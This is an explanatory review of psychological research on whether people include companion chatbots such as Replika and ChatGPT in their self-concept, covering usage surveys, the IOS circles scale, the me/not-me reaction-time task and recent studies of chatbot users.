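# Do Companion Chatbots Become Part of Their Users' Self-Concept? The Evidence and the Consequences

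## What it means for another to become part of the self

People in close relationships come to describe themselves differently. A woman who marries a climber may start to think of herself as someone at home in the mountains, and may count her husband's rescue training among the things "we" can do. Psychologists call this including the other in the self, and have studied it in couples and friends since the 1980s. Companion chatbots raise the question of whether people can include software in the self in the same way. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that someone uses for an ongoing social relationship. It may be an app built for the purpose, such as Replika, or a general assistant, such as ChatGPT, that the user treats as a friend, partner or confidant.

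Whether chatbots become part of their users' self-concept matters because the company that controls a chatbot can change its manner overnight, for every user at once, or switch it off. If users have made the chatbot part of how they represent themselves, a company that changes the model also changes something they count as their own. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studies people's bonds with these systems, sees real benefits in such bonds. He also sees a risk, according to *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), that users become exposed to emotional harm from what the company does. That worry is about losing a companion. Losing part of oneself would be a further harm, and establishing it would require different evidence.

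### How many people use chatbots socially

The most often quoted figure for the United States is 27%, from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey conducted that May. The figure is the share of internet-using adults who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. These include romantic chat, advice on personal matters and company when lonely, but also amusing oneself, which about two-thirds of the group had done. One in five of this group had turned to AI when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of internet-using adults. Of the whole group, 31% called their chatbot a friend. Asked how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all.

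In February 2026, one in ten US adults reported using chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Among adults under 30, the share was one in five, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

Figures for teenagers depend even more on the wording of the question. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of US teens had used an AI companion at least once, but only 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) also found that 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice, while 16% used them for casual conversation. In data from more than 5,500 students, The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, found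 that more than one in ten talked to AI for companionship and nearly three in five had used it when sad, stressed or lonely. Those students attended schools enrolled in the charity's programmes, so they may not be typical of teenagers, and using a chatbot while sad doesn't necessarily mean using it as a companion. The best recent source outside the United States is a Gallup survey of over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third of them had used AI as a companion. Almost half of the Australians with such a companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

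Social use is common, but deep involvement is much less common. Common Sense Media's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 77% of US teens had used AI in their free time, but only 11% of teen users enjoyed it "a lot". If chatbots do become part of anyone's self-concept, they probably do so for a minority of the people surveyed.

That minority may be using a general-purpose model rather than an app designed for intimacy. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed data on 467 British and American adults who talked with AI for social purposes. When asked to name their companion, 74.9% named a general-purpose model and 19.7% named a dedicated companion app.

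### Self-expansion and the social baseline

A person's self-concept is the set of traits, roles, abilities and memories they use to represent who they are. In 1986 Arthur and Elaine Aron proposed the self-expansion model, an account of how relationships change the self-concept.

The Arons' account has two parts. The first is that people want to enlarge their potential efficacy, meaning their capacity to reach whatever goals they may come to have. They seek this for its own sake, much as they might explore a new town without having an errand there. The second is that each partner in a close relationship experiences the other's resources, perspectives and identities as to some extent his or her own (Branand, Mashek and Aron, 2019, *Pair-Bonding as Inclusion of Other in the Self*). Resources are things like money, knowledge and contacts. Taking on a perspective means, for example, seeing a family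 quarrel partly through the partner's eyes. Identities are the traits and roles that make the partner a particular person. A husband may find that his wife's standing as a local doctor has become part of how he thinks of himself in the town. Because the claim is only that partners experience these things as their own "to some extent", it is compatible with both of them knowing who is who.

*Manipulation of Self-Expansion Alters Responses to Attractive Alternative Partners* describes the self as expanding rapidly early in a romance, with strong pleasure and excitement, and then more slowly as the partner becomes predictable.

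In the model, a person can expand the self without including another person in it, for example by learning to sail. Similarly, a user who learns Portuguese from a chatbot might see himself as more capable but consider the chatbot no more a part of him than a textbook. Users' reports that they have grown are therefore weak evidence that they have included the chatbot in the self.

Branand and colleagues describe a later refinement that sorts changes by whether the self-concept gains or loses content and whether that content is good or bad. People may gain good traits (self-expansion in the strict sense), lose bad ones (self-pruning), lose good ones (self-contraction) or gain bad ones (self-adulteration). In couples, the first two are associated with greater satisfaction and commitment, and the last two with less. A chatbot user could in principle change in any of these ways, becoming more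 patient in argument, for instance, or no longer thinking of himself as someone who can make up his own mind.

Social baseline theory starts from the physiological fact that animals must take in more energy than they spend, so they benefit from sharing the work of survival. Chilean rats, for example, cut their metabolic rate by almost half when they huddle in the cold. Gross and Medina-DeVilliers (2020), in *Cognitive Processes Unfold in a Social Context*, review the evidence that human brains are built to rely on this kind of sharing. In this theory, having supportive people around is the normal condition, and a person alone must spend extra effort to make up for their absence. *Loneliness, Social Integration and Consumption of Sugar-Containing Beverages* distinguishes two ways that other people save us effort. In risk distribution, a group divides the work of watching for danger, which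 requires only company. Load sharing depends on trust and interdependence, and it occurs between partners, relatives and close friends. The best-known evidence comes from brain scans of people who held a partner's hand while expecting an electric shock, but the effect may also extend to perception. People who imagined a supportive person judged a hill less steep than people who imagined someone they had negative feelings about. Baselines also vary, since people whose families and friends have let them down have less reason to count on help.

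### Three meanings of "part of me"

Put side by side, these theories give the phrase "part of me" at least three meanings, which ordinary speech runs together.

Felt closeness is the sense of being interconnected with another. Psychologists usually measure it with the Inclusion of Other in the Self (IOS) scale, on which a person picks one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles. Trait confusion is a blurring in the self-concept itself. A person hesitates over whether a trait is their own when only one of the pair has it, and the me/not-me task, a reaction-time test, is designed to detect that hesitation. The third meaning is reliance, in which a person counts the other's abilities when judging their own. This is narrower than dependence, since a commuter can depend on a train without counting its speed as one of their own abilities.

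An invented user makes the differences easier to see. Anders is a widowed bookkeeper who talks most evenings with a chatbot he named Juno.

Suppose a user feels closer to his chatbot, Juno, than to any living person, and would readily pick the most overlapping pair of circles to represent their relationship. He thinks of Juno as quick and playful and of himself as slow and rather solemn, and he never mixes the two up, so he shows no trait confusion. He also doesn't rely on Juno, since he makes his own decisions and writes his own letters.

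Now suppose instead that Anders regards Juno as a clever program and would pick circles that barely touch. After a year of talking with Juno in the evenings, though, he has begun to hesitate when asked whether he is playful. Juno is playful, and Anders used to say at once that he was not. He feels no special warmth toward Juno, and he manages just as well on evenings when the service is down.

In a third version, Anders is neither fond of Juno nor confused about his own character. But Juno has drafted all his difficult letters for a year, and he has come to think he is good at writing them, so he agrees to write to his estranged brother on behalf of the whole family. He counts the chatbot's skill as part of his own ability, and if the service closed he would find out how much of that ability was his.

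Each version of Anders could lose something different when the company changes or withdraws the model. A colder tone would hurt the first. The second might not mind the new tone, and might stay a little more playful long after the model had stopped being so. The third could accept a change of personality if the model still drafted well, but would be in trouble if the company withdrew it. Saying only that a company has edited part of the user's self does not distinguish between these cases.

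Some researchers would not draw so sharp a separation. *Beyond Overlap* (He, Lee and Yao, 2026) proposes that AI enters the self by several routes: as a tool that extends what people can do, as a relational other, and as an influence on how they understand who they are. He and colleagues expect these routes to reinforce one another and treat the result as a single thing, the inclusion of AI in the self. Consistent with that view, when students and employees in China answered four pictorial items about the overlap, distance, centrality and size of AI in relation to the self, their answers formed one factor. But people interpret all four pictures by introspection, so this result shows that they answer such pictures consistently, not that someone who draws AI close to the self also confuses its traits with their own or counts its skills as theirs. He and colleagues also distinguish inclusion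 from technological dependence, which may be just habit, and from the use of AI as an external aid to thinking, which need not affect the self-concept.

Failing to distinguish closeness, confusion between self and other, and reliance has done less harm with human couples. Spouses who feel close usually also share a household, a history and many habits, so the three can easily develop together. A chatbot can provide fluent help without intimacy, or intimacy to someone who needs no help, so there is less reason to assume that one brings the others.

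### What overlap is not

Self-other overlap, or overlap for short, is the degree to which a person represents another as part of the self. It is easy to confuse with several related ideas.

Attachment is the concept closest to overlap. An attached person tries to stay close to the other, suffers on separation, turns to the other for comfort, and explores more confidently with the other as a base. De Freitas argues that users of companion chatbots show all four signs, though he rates the evidence for the last as the most tentative. Attachment describes what a person seeks from another, while overlap describes what the person's self-concept contains. Either can occur without the other. A man can be deeply attached to a sister he regards as his opposite in everything, or adopt an old teacher's whole outlook and have no wish to see the teacher again. Grief when a chatbot changes could come from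 attachment alone, so it is not in itself a sign of overlap.

Psychologists call bonds with celebrities and other media figures parasocial because the celebrity doesn't know the fan. A chatbot responds to what the user has just written, which is why De Freitas classes AI companions as reciprocal and celebrities as not. Even if a chatbot has no mind, the Arons' theory can still apply, since inclusion is a fact about one person's self-concept. But what that person believes about the other does seem to matter. Branand and colleagues report two studies in which people who thought their partner was satisfied also tended to think their partner felt close to them, and people who believed this tended to feel closer themselves. In the Elon University survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, those users should be more likely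 than others to feel overlap.

Believing that a chatbot cares comes close to mind perception, the attribution of feeling or agency to another being or machine. Sahandi and Banks found that users need not perceive a mind in a chatbot before taking it into the self. Some users in their sample had reached deep companionship, including high overlap, without attributing a mind to the AI. The questionnaire covered feeling and consciousness but not agency, so these users may still have thought of the chatbot as something that plans and acts.

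Finally, people treat possessions as extensions of themselves. A violinist may feel the loss of her instrument as an injury, and theorists of the extended self hold that such objects become part of the self-concept. A chatbot is similar in some ways, especially once its user has shaped it. In the Elon University survey, 28% of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them, and 19% had named it. Unlike a violin, however, a chatbot gives opinions that its user may adopt. The user may also feel that the chatbot is hers, as a violinist does about her violin, but it belongs to a company and can change without her choosing it.

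## How psychologists test for overlap between self and other

To test for overlap between self and other, psychologists either ask people to judge the relationship or look for signs that people do not control, in reaction times, memory errors or brain activity. People can usually say how close they feel to someone, but they are less likely to notice that they have begun to confuse that person's traits with their own, so asking them about this confusion may reveal little. The two kinds of test do not always give the same result, so it matters which one a study used.

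### The seven circles

The IOS scale (Aron, Aron and Smollan, 1992) is the quickest and most widely used of these tests. The participant thinks of a particular person and picks one of seven pairs of circles, which range from two that don't touch to two that almost coincide. The number of the pair is the score. In the key in SPARQtools' *Inclusion of Other in Self* (2022), 1 means no overlap, 4 means equal overlap and 7 means most overlap. The key sets no threshold for counting someone as having included the other in the self. Researchers instead compare scores between relationships or relate them to other measurements.

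Aron, Aron and Smollan found that people answered the single picture question consistently when they retook it or took an alternate form. According to the summary in Good Medicine's *The Inclusion of Other in the Self Scale (IOS)*, scores also agreed with longer questionnaires on closeness and intimacy, and had little to do with a wish to make a good impression.

The original participants were students. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2015), in *Measuring the Closeness of Relationships*, repeated the evaluation online with 772 American adults in three studies. In one, 120 people each rated their relationship with one of three people, the person closest to them, a good friend or an acquaintance, and the average scores were 5.2, 3.7 and 2.3 respectively. In the largest study, 452 people also filled in longer questionnaires. Their IOS scores correlated .79 with a scale of love for the other person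 (1 would be perfect agreement) and .56 with a scale of liking, which measures favourable opinion more than affection. The IOS scale correlated .85 with an index that combined six measures of closeness.

Those figures are high partly because the sample mixed spouses with acquaintances, and any two sensible measures of closeness will score spouses higher. The correlations were weaker when Gächter and colleagues asked 200 people only about their closest relationship. In that sample, the IOS scale correlated .54 with a two-question rating of closeness and .41 with an inventory of time spent together, shared activities and influence. Among the 208 students in the 1992 study, the same two correlations were .34 and .22.

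So the circles can stand in for a much longer questionnaire about closeness, at least when relationships differ widely. But Gächter and colleagues compared them only with other questionnaires about the relationship, so their results don't show whether people who choose the overlapping circles represent themselves differently from people who don't.

### The me/not-me task

Suppose a shy man is married to an outgoing woman, and he is asked whether he is outgoing. If what he knows about himself has become mixed with what he knows about her, he'll take slightly longer to answer "no", because her outgoingness will incline him to answer "yes". Aron, Aron, Tudor and Nelson built a test on this idea in 1991.

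Zickfeld and Schubert (2016), in *Revisiting and Extending a Response Latency Measure of Inclusion of Other*, describe the procedure. Married participants first rated 90 adjectives on a seven-point scale for themselves, for their spouse and for the entertainer Bill Cosby, whom they all knew of but were not close to. A computer then showed them the adjectives again, one at a time, and they answered "me" or "not me" as fast as they could.

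To score the test, the researchers treated ratings of 5 to 7 as "true of this person" and 1 to 3 as "not true". They dropped the 4s, along with adjectives that were true of all three people or of none. That left adjectives on which the participant matched only the spouse or only Cosby. If participants took longer over the adjectives on which they differed from the spouse, the researchers counted the extra time as evidence of overlap.

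The comparison with Cosby controls for the possibility that people answer faster about any trait they share with someone else, whoever it is. If they did, matching Cosby would speed up answers as much as matching the spouse, and the two averages would be the same.

The second version of Anders, the bookkeeper, feels no special warmth toward his chatbot Juno but has begun to hesitate over whether he is playful. In this example, he takes the test with Juno in place of the spouse and a television weather presenter in place of Cosby. The reaction times below are invented, and a real test would use dozens of adjectives.

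| Adjective | True of Anders? | True of Juno? | True of the presenter? | Invented reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Yes | Yes | No | 840 ms |
| Boastful | No | No | Yes | 900 ms |
| Solemn | Yes | No | Yes | 930 ms |
| Playful | No | Yes | No | 1,010 ms |

Anders matches Juno on "patient" and "boastful", and his average time for those two is 870 milliseconds. He differs from Juno on "solemn" and "playful", where his average is 970. His overlap score is the difference, 100 milliseconds.

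If he took 1,210 milliseconds over "playful", the second average would rise to 1,070 and the score to 200. If he were instead tired and took 150 milliseconds longer over every word, the score would stay at 100. If he also took 100 milliseconds longer over "patient" and "boastful", the words on which he differs from the presenter, the score would fall to zero, because he would be hesitating as much over his differences from the presenter as over his differences from Juno.

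The score can also fall because Juno has had more effect. Suppose Anders comes to see himself as playful, rates himself that way and answers "me" in 850 milliseconds. "Playful" now counts as a match. The average for matching words becomes about 863 milliseconds, "solemn" is the only mismatch left, and the score drops to about 67. The test detects conflict between his traits and Juno's, so it no longer detects a trait of Juno's once he has fully adopted it.

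The first evidence for the effect was weak. The 1991 experiment had ten participants. Zickfeld and Schubert recalculated its result and got a p-value of .027 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The stricter two-tailed test gives about .054, just over the usual cut-off of .05. Aron and his colleagues also reported a follow-up experiment in which they did not find the effect.

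Two papers from 1999 were more encouraging. In *Relationship Closeness as Including Other in the Self*, Aron and Fraley found that reaction-time overlap varied with how close people felt to their romantic partners. Their participants were 150 students at New York University, according to Florida Tech's *Self-Other Overlap & Close Relationships*. Smith, Coats and Walling instead had participants judge whether each adjective described their partner. People were slower when the partner differed from them, and more so if they had chosen circles with more overlap. But Zickfeld and Schubert point out that no two of these papers analysed the data in the same way. When researchers can choose among several analyses, a chance result can more easily look like a finding.

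Zickfeld and Schubert therefore registered their analysis in advance and ran the task online with a final sample of 339 Americans. About half thought of a close friend and the rest of a distant acquaintance. Each participant judged 60 adjectives twice. The researchers gave each adjective a match score instead of sorting the adjectives into matches and mismatches. The score ran from -0.5, when the participant and the other person were at opposite ends of the scale, to 0.5, when they were at the same end.

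Participants generally answered faster about matching traits, but this alone does not show overlap. The theory predicts that matching matters more when the other person is close, and the results fit this prediction. The gap between a complete mismatch and a complete match was 74 milliseconds wider for close friends than for acquaintances (95% confidence interval 9 to 138), and a typical answer took about a second. Also as predicted, participants who thought of a close friend rather than an acquaintance were slower on traits where they and the other person differed, but no faster on traits they shared.

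This is the best evidence that the task works, and it is still modest. Zickfeld and Schubert advise caution about the difference between friends and acquaintances, which was no longer statistically significant when they used only each participant's first 60 answers. An effect this small can show up when large groups are compared, but it would be unwise to conclude from a few dozen key presses that somebody else has become part of a particular person's self-concept.

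### Memory errors and free self-descriptions

Reaction times are noisy, so a test that doesn't depend on speed is useful. Mashek, Aron and Boncimino (2003), in *Confusions of Self With Close Others*, had people rate some traits for themselves, different traits for someone close, such as a partner or best friend, and still others for someone less close, such as a media personality. In a surprise memory test, participants then saw the traits again and had to say whom they had rated each one for. A man who had rated "stubborn" for his best friend might remember rating it for himself.

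The score compares the number of such mix-ups between self and close other with the number between self and a less close person. Researchers need this comparison because a forgetful participant will make mistakes of every kind. In all three of their studies, Mashek and colleagues found more confusion between self and close others than between either and less close people.

Similarity could also explain the extra errors. Someone who has forgotten whom he rated as stubborn may guess whom the word fits, and because friends are often alike, he may guess wrong. Mashek and colleagues report several results suggesting that closeness, not similarity or familiarity, produced the errors. Zickfeld and Schubert found closeness and similarity harder to separate in the me/not-me task. A match sped up participants' answers more when they thought the other person was more similar to them, just as it did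 when they were closer to that person. The researchers had predicted that similarity would make no difference.

The 1991 paper contained two other tests. In one, participants divided money more evenly with a friend than with someone they knew less well, even when the other person would not learn who had decided the split. This result fits the idea that people treat a friend's resources as partly their own, but ordinary generosity toward a friend would also explain it.

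In the other, participants pictured various objects with themselves, their mother or someone less close, and later tried to recall the objects. They remembered fewer of those they had pictured with themselves or their mother, which the researchers took to mean that people process their mother much as they process themselves. Myers (2009), in *Self-Other Overlap and Its Relationship to Perspective Taking*, tried the test with a best friend and an acquaintance and could not reproduce the result. His participants recalled 36% of the objects they had pictured with themselves, but they remembered the best friend's objects about as well as the acquaintance's (43% and 45%). The failure isn't decisive, because some participants ran out of time before seeing all 60 objects and Myers used a best friend instead of a mother. Still, he found no evidence that the recall test measured overlap, and he dropped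 it from his later analyses.

The simplest way to see whether a self-concept has changed is to ask people to describe themselves and then ask again later. The Arons used this method to study falling in love. They tested first- and second-year undergraduates five times over ten weeks in the autumn term, when many could be expected to fall in love. At each session, 329 students listed words that described them and reported whether they had fallen in love. After students fell in love, their lists changed more and covered more areas of life. Another 529 students completed questionnaires instead, and those who fell in love had higher self-esteem and more confidence in their abilities afterwards. Changes in mood did not seem to account for either result.

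These studies have an advantage over the other tests because they followed people from before the relationship began. But they measured growth, which can occur without overlap. To detect overlap, a researcher would also have to describe the partner and check whether the new words on a student's list came from that description.

### Does the IOS scale measure more than closeness?

Much of what psychologists believe about overlap depends on the circles because they are so easy to use. The main objection is that they measure how close people feel, or even how much they like someone, and that the answers don't justify calling the result "inclusion in the self". For example, a man in love may choose the most overlapping pair of circles because it looks like a picture of love.

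The scale's developers claimed only that it captures people's sense of being interconnected with someone, whatever produces that sense. Scores can also change quickly. In a well-known experiment, pairs of participants who took turns answering increasingly personal questions chose more overlapping circles afterwards than pairs who had made small talk. *The experimental generation of interpersonal closeness* describes the goal as creating a temporary feeling of closeness, not an actual ongoing relationship. One conversation might have changed participants' self-concepts, but it more plausibly changed how they felt.

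Myers tested the objection directly. He asked 132 undergraduates to complete eleven measures of their closeness to or overlap with their best friend. Some measures were about the relationship, including the circles and a question about how readily the participant would say "we". Others compared the participant's traits with the friend's without mentioning the relationship. For example, participants ticked adjectives that described themselves and, at least several days later, adjectives that described the friend. Myers then calculated the share of their own adjectives that they had also ticked for the friend.

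The eleven measures did not all correlate with one another, as they should have if they measured the same thing. The circles formed a group with saying "we", feeling similar and being influenced by the friend. The trait comparisons formed a second group, statistically unrelated to the first. For instance, the correlation between the circles and shared positive adjectives was only .11. Batson and colleagues had found hints of this in 1997, when the circles, a rating of similarity and a comparison of traits correlated between -.03 and .20 with one another.

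Both kinds of measure distinguished friends from acquaintances. On average, Myers's participants applied 63% of the positive adjectives they had chosen for themselves to their best friend, and 48% to an acquaintance. But people who chose more overlapping circles for their best friend were not noticeably more likely to describe that friend in the same words as themselves.

This shows that a high IOS score is poor evidence that two people have similar traits. It doesn't quite show that the score is poor evidence of overlap, because the Arons didn't define inclusion as having traits in common. Two strangers can both be shy and punctual without including each other in the self, and a husband who knows that he and his wife are opposites may still be slow to say which of them is impulsive. Myers's trait comparisons measured how well two descriptions agree, whereas the me/not-me task measures whether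 one description interferes with the other.

People who choose more overlapping circles also tend to show more of this interference. Aron and Fraley found this link in 1999, as did Smith, Coats and Walling. In Zickfeld and Schubert's larger study, the effect of a match grew by 51 milliseconds for each standard deviation on the IOS scale, with a confidence interval from 16 to 85. The evidence for that link was stronger than the evidence for a difference between friends and acquaintances. Aron and Fraley also found that reaction-time overlap was related little, if at all, to how much time couples spent together or how many activities they shared, but it did predict whether relationships lasted over the next three months. The slowed answers therefore probably reflect more than familiarity with the partner's habits.

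I would not say this rescues the strong reading of the circles, though, and the reason is in the same data.

 

Zickfeld and Schubert got similar results with other questionnaires. The effect of a match grew by 59 milliseconds for each standard deviation on a scale of how strongly people feel moved to meet the other person's needs, and by about 35 milliseconds on two other measures of closeness. Interference seems to increase with closeness however researchers measure it, and not especially when they use the picture of overlapping circles. Zickfeld and Schubert also concede that they found no advantage in using their complicated task over the simple picture.

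On this evidence, the IOS scale is a good measure of felt closeness. People who feel close to someone tend to show some confusion between their own traits and that person's, but the link is loose enough that many people will have one without the other. Researchers who use only the IOS scale to study another kind of target, such as a chatbot, have to assume that closeness and trait confusion are still linked.

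Felt closeness may also change people in ways that comparing traits at a single moment misses. In a later experiment, Myers found that participants who felt closer to another person shifted their own beliefs further toward that person's, even after he controlled for empathy and how positively they regarded the person. If a woman and her friend appear similar on a test, most overlap tests can't distinguish whether she has become more like the friend or is projecting her own traits onto the friend. Only repeated measurements of the woman over time can show which.

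### Groups, brands and other targets

Researchers have long used these tests for more than relationships between individuals. They have used both the circles and the me/not-me task for groups, replacing the spouse with a student fraternity, for example. They have also adapted the circles to nature, to God and to the person's community. SPARQtools reports that formerly incarcerated people who felt closer to their communities had more stable housing and better jobs, though that could be because a steady home and job make people feel closer to a community.

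Researchers can easily change the target, because the software that accompanies *Continuous inclusion of other in the self* lets them relabel the circles as they like. It also offers a version with extra pairs of circles at the low end of the scale, for when most people report little overlap.

Brands are perhaps the closest precedent for companion chatbots, since a company makes them and can change them. In *Overlap between Mental Representations of Self and Brand*, Trump and Brucks (2012) measured response times, as in the me/not-me task. People responded relatively faster to characteristics on which they resembled a brand they loved than to those on which they differed. Trump and Brucks concluded that the self can overlap even with something inanimate and seemingly impersonal.

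That would be a striking result for the question of chatbots, but it needs careful interpretation. People generally answer faster for matching traits, as Zickfeld and Schubert showed, so the useful comparison is between a brand someone loves and one they feel indifferent about. People also choose brands that suit them. Someone who prides himself on being rugged will quickly say "me" to that word and may love a brand of boots for the same reason, even if the boots haven't changed how he sees himself.

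*When a Threat to the Brand Is a Threat* (2012) reports four studies of how people react when a brand they identify with is threatened. When the researchers had primed participants to think about themselves, those with low implicit self-esteem (automatic self-regard) defended the brand, while those with high implicit self-esteem did not. People also defended the brand less if they had first had a chance to affirm something they valued about themselves. It is hard to see why self-affirmation would matter if they merely thought well of the brand. The experiments suggest that people can tie some of their self-worth to a brand, but they do not show that anyone confuses the brand's traits with their own.

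A researcher could use the me/not-me task or the memory test unchanged for a character in a novel, because a character has traits in much the way a friend does. Neither test suits a phone well, because words like "timid" and "generous" don't describe it. A participant could still choose a pair of circles for his phone, but he might do so to show that he loves it, depends on it or just always has it in his pocket.

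Companion chatbots are more like characters than phones in that users readily describe them as playful, patient or blunt. Every test described here could therefore be used with them. Sahandi and Banks, for instance, analysed users' answers to an adapted version of the circles test.

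## What companion users report about overlap with their chatbot

In two surveys, people who use chatbots for company rated their overlap with the chatbot on the seven-point IOS scale. Replika users reported more overlap with their chatbot than with a close friend. In a broader group, most of whom talked to general assistants such as ChatGPT, some reported no overlap, and a small minority reported at least as much as people typically do with the person closest to them. As with couples and friends, these ratings are better evidence that users feel close to the chatbot than that they confuse its traits with their own.

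### Replika compared with friends and family

For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) posted a survey in four Reddit communities where users discuss the app. The 101 people in the final sample each rated eight relationships in random order: with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a brand they often bought, an app they often used, and their Replika. For each one, they picked a pair of circles, rated their satisfaction with the relationship, and rated how far they agreed that they could count on the other "when things go wrong".

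Replika scored higher than a close friend and lower than a close family member on all three questions. Everything else scored lower than Replika. The team published this work in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 as *Mourning the loss of AI companions*, and De Freitas gives the same order for closeness in his summary. The 2024 abstract makes the stronger claim that users are closer to Replika than to "their best human friend". But the survey asked about a close friend, and many people are closer to their best friend than to their other close friends.

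Every participant rated all eight relationships, so a habit of picking very overlapping circles for everything can't explain the order, as it could explain a high score in a survey that asks only about the chatbot. But the order alone doesn't show whether Replika scored high or people scored low. A user who gives Replika a 6 and a friend a 5 feels closer to Replika, and so does a user who gives them a 3 and a 2. The second user's 3, however, is below the 3.7 that Americans gave a good friend on average in the study by Gächter and colleagues.

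These participants seem not to have been very close to other people. They felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest they may have been more reclusive and more focused on technology than most people. The paper also cites an earlier description of typical Replika users as people who want to be more social, have few friends offline or are going through hard times. Someone like that could feel closer to a chatbot than to a close friend without feeling very close to the chatbot.

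The wording of the survey may have raised Replika's ratings too. Participants rated "your close friend (other than Replika)", so they could see which relationship interested the researchers, and the phrase implied that Replika might count as a friend. People who have joined a forum about their chatbot may also want to show outsiders that the relationship is real.

The question about support measures reliance more than closeness. But the answers don't show that users see the chatbot's abilities as their own, since a person can rely on his brother in a crisis without feeling more capable himself.

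### Which users, and which chatbot

Samples of Replika users differ greatly depending on where researchers recruit them. In this survey, the average age was 31 and 23% of participants were women. The same team also surveyed Replika users about how they would feel if they lost various things. They posted that survey on the app's official forums with the help of its chief executive, and those participants had an average age of 51.5 and were 42% women. In *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 Replika users through social media and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. These users had an average age of 39, and 43% were women.

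None of these is a random sample of Replika's users, so the ranking from one may not hold exactly in the others. In the Reddit sample, users who had a romantic relationship with their Replika reported more closeness than those who had a friendship, and lifetime subscribers also reported more. About 37% of participants described their Replika as a partner, so a sample with fewer romances might well have ranked a close friend first.

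De Freitas and colleagues wanted to study an unusual group closely, and they don't claim that their participants represent the public. Their sample is enough to show that some people feel closer to a chatbot than to a friend, but not how common the feeling is. Boles reports that De Freitas has also said he doesn't know how much of the findings from the team's analysis of Reddit posts is due to users' circumstances and how much to the design of the apps, though he suspects both contribute.

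The team got a very different result in a similar study of ChatGPT users. According to De Freitas, these users consistently ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. If the list was the same as in the Replika survey, that includes their relationship with a stranger.

Any difference in overlap between Replika and ChatGPT users may come from who chooses each app rather than from its design, since someone looking for a partner is more likely to download Replika. How a company markets a chatbot is also a poor guide to how people use it. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 101 heavy users of each product and interviewed 30 people, and found that some used Replika as a writing assistant and some confided in ChatGPT. Earlier studies they cite found that around a fifth of ChatGPT users treat it as a social and emotional companion. If that is right, an average across ChatGPT users mostly reflects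 people who want help with tasks, and we can learn little from it about the minority who want company.

### A scale for machine companionship

Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, studied that minority. All her participants said they talked to an AI for social purposes, whatever product they used. Researchers had measured such relationships with the IOS scale and with scales for love, trust, addiction and many other things, and Banks wanted a scale for companionship itself. She defines machine companionship as a coordinated connection between a person and a machine that unfolds over time, feels positive, and is valuable to the person for its own sake.

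Banks recruited 500 people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, 100 of them because they used Replika or Character.AI, and found 20 more on Reddit. Participants named their companion and pasted in two conversations with it to prove that it existed. After Banks removed careless and unsuitable responses, 467 people remained. They spent an average of five and a half hours a week with their companion.

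These people rated 44 statements about their connection with the companion, whose name the survey inserted into each one. Banks used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to rate alike, and kept 12 statements in two groups. The seven statements in the first group, which she calls eudaimonic exchange, describe a connection that is inspiring, meaningful or collaborative, or that "makes me better". The five in the second, connective coordination, describe a strong bond, mutual care and being in each other's presence. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants averaged 5.32 for exchange and 4.25 for coordination. The same two groups fit the answers of another 249 people reasonably well.

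Banks also gave participants the circles. The two companionship scores together accounted for about 45% of the variation in how much overlap people chose. Users who felt that they and the chatbot were together in something (coordination) tended to choose more overlap, with a standardised coefficient of .51. Feeling improved by the chatbot (exchange) was a weaker predictor, at .21.

That result fits the self-expansion model's distinction between growing as a person and including someone else in the self. But the evidence for the distinction is weak here because the two companionship scores correlated at .70. Most people who felt improved also felt bonded, so it is hard to tell what each feeling contributes.

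Banks also found no significant association between the companion's age and either score. Some of the dates were unreliable, since the oldest companion was recorded as 533 months old, or more than 44 years. Even with accurate dates, a survey that questions each person once can't show whether a relationship deepens over time. People who never grew close to their chatbot may also have given it up before the survey began.

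### Five profiles

Sahandi and Banks looked for distinct kinds of user in the answers of the same 467 people, so their results don't independently support Banks's. Their method, latent profile analysis, sorts people into groups with similar patterns of scores across several measures. Researchers try different numbers of groups and keep a solution that fits the data well and makes sense, rather than defining the groups beforehand.

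The analysis used the two companionship scores, the IOS scale, mind perception (here, how much users thought the chatbot could feel) and utilitarian motivation (how much its usefulness motivated them to talk to it). It produced five profiles. The table gives each profile's average scores, all on scales from 1 to 7. Relatedness is how much talking with the chatbot gave people a sense of closeness and care, and loneliness is how lonely they had felt in the previous two weeks.

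| Profile | Share of users | IOS | Mind perception | Utilitarian motivation | Relatedness | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.00 | 1.13 | 4.56 | 2.67 | 4.05 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.28 | 1.69 | 5.40 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.38 | 3.43 | 5.21 | 4.29 | 3.92 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 4.58 | 3.36 | 6.23 | 5.10 | 3.39 |
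| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 5.69 | 3.94 | 6.95 | 6.00 | 2.63 |
| Everyone | 100% | 3.46 | 2.78 | 5.69 | 4.20 | 3.52 |

The average IOS score of 3.46 is a little below the 3.7 that Gächter and colleagues' participants gave a good friend. The intimate-bonded users scored 5.69, above the 5.2 that those participants gave the person closest to them. This second comparison is biased in the chatbots' favor, because the intimate-bonded group was defined partly by high IOS scores, while the 5.2 is an average over everyone who rated their closest relationship. The group is also small, at about 30 people (6.5% of a sample of 467).

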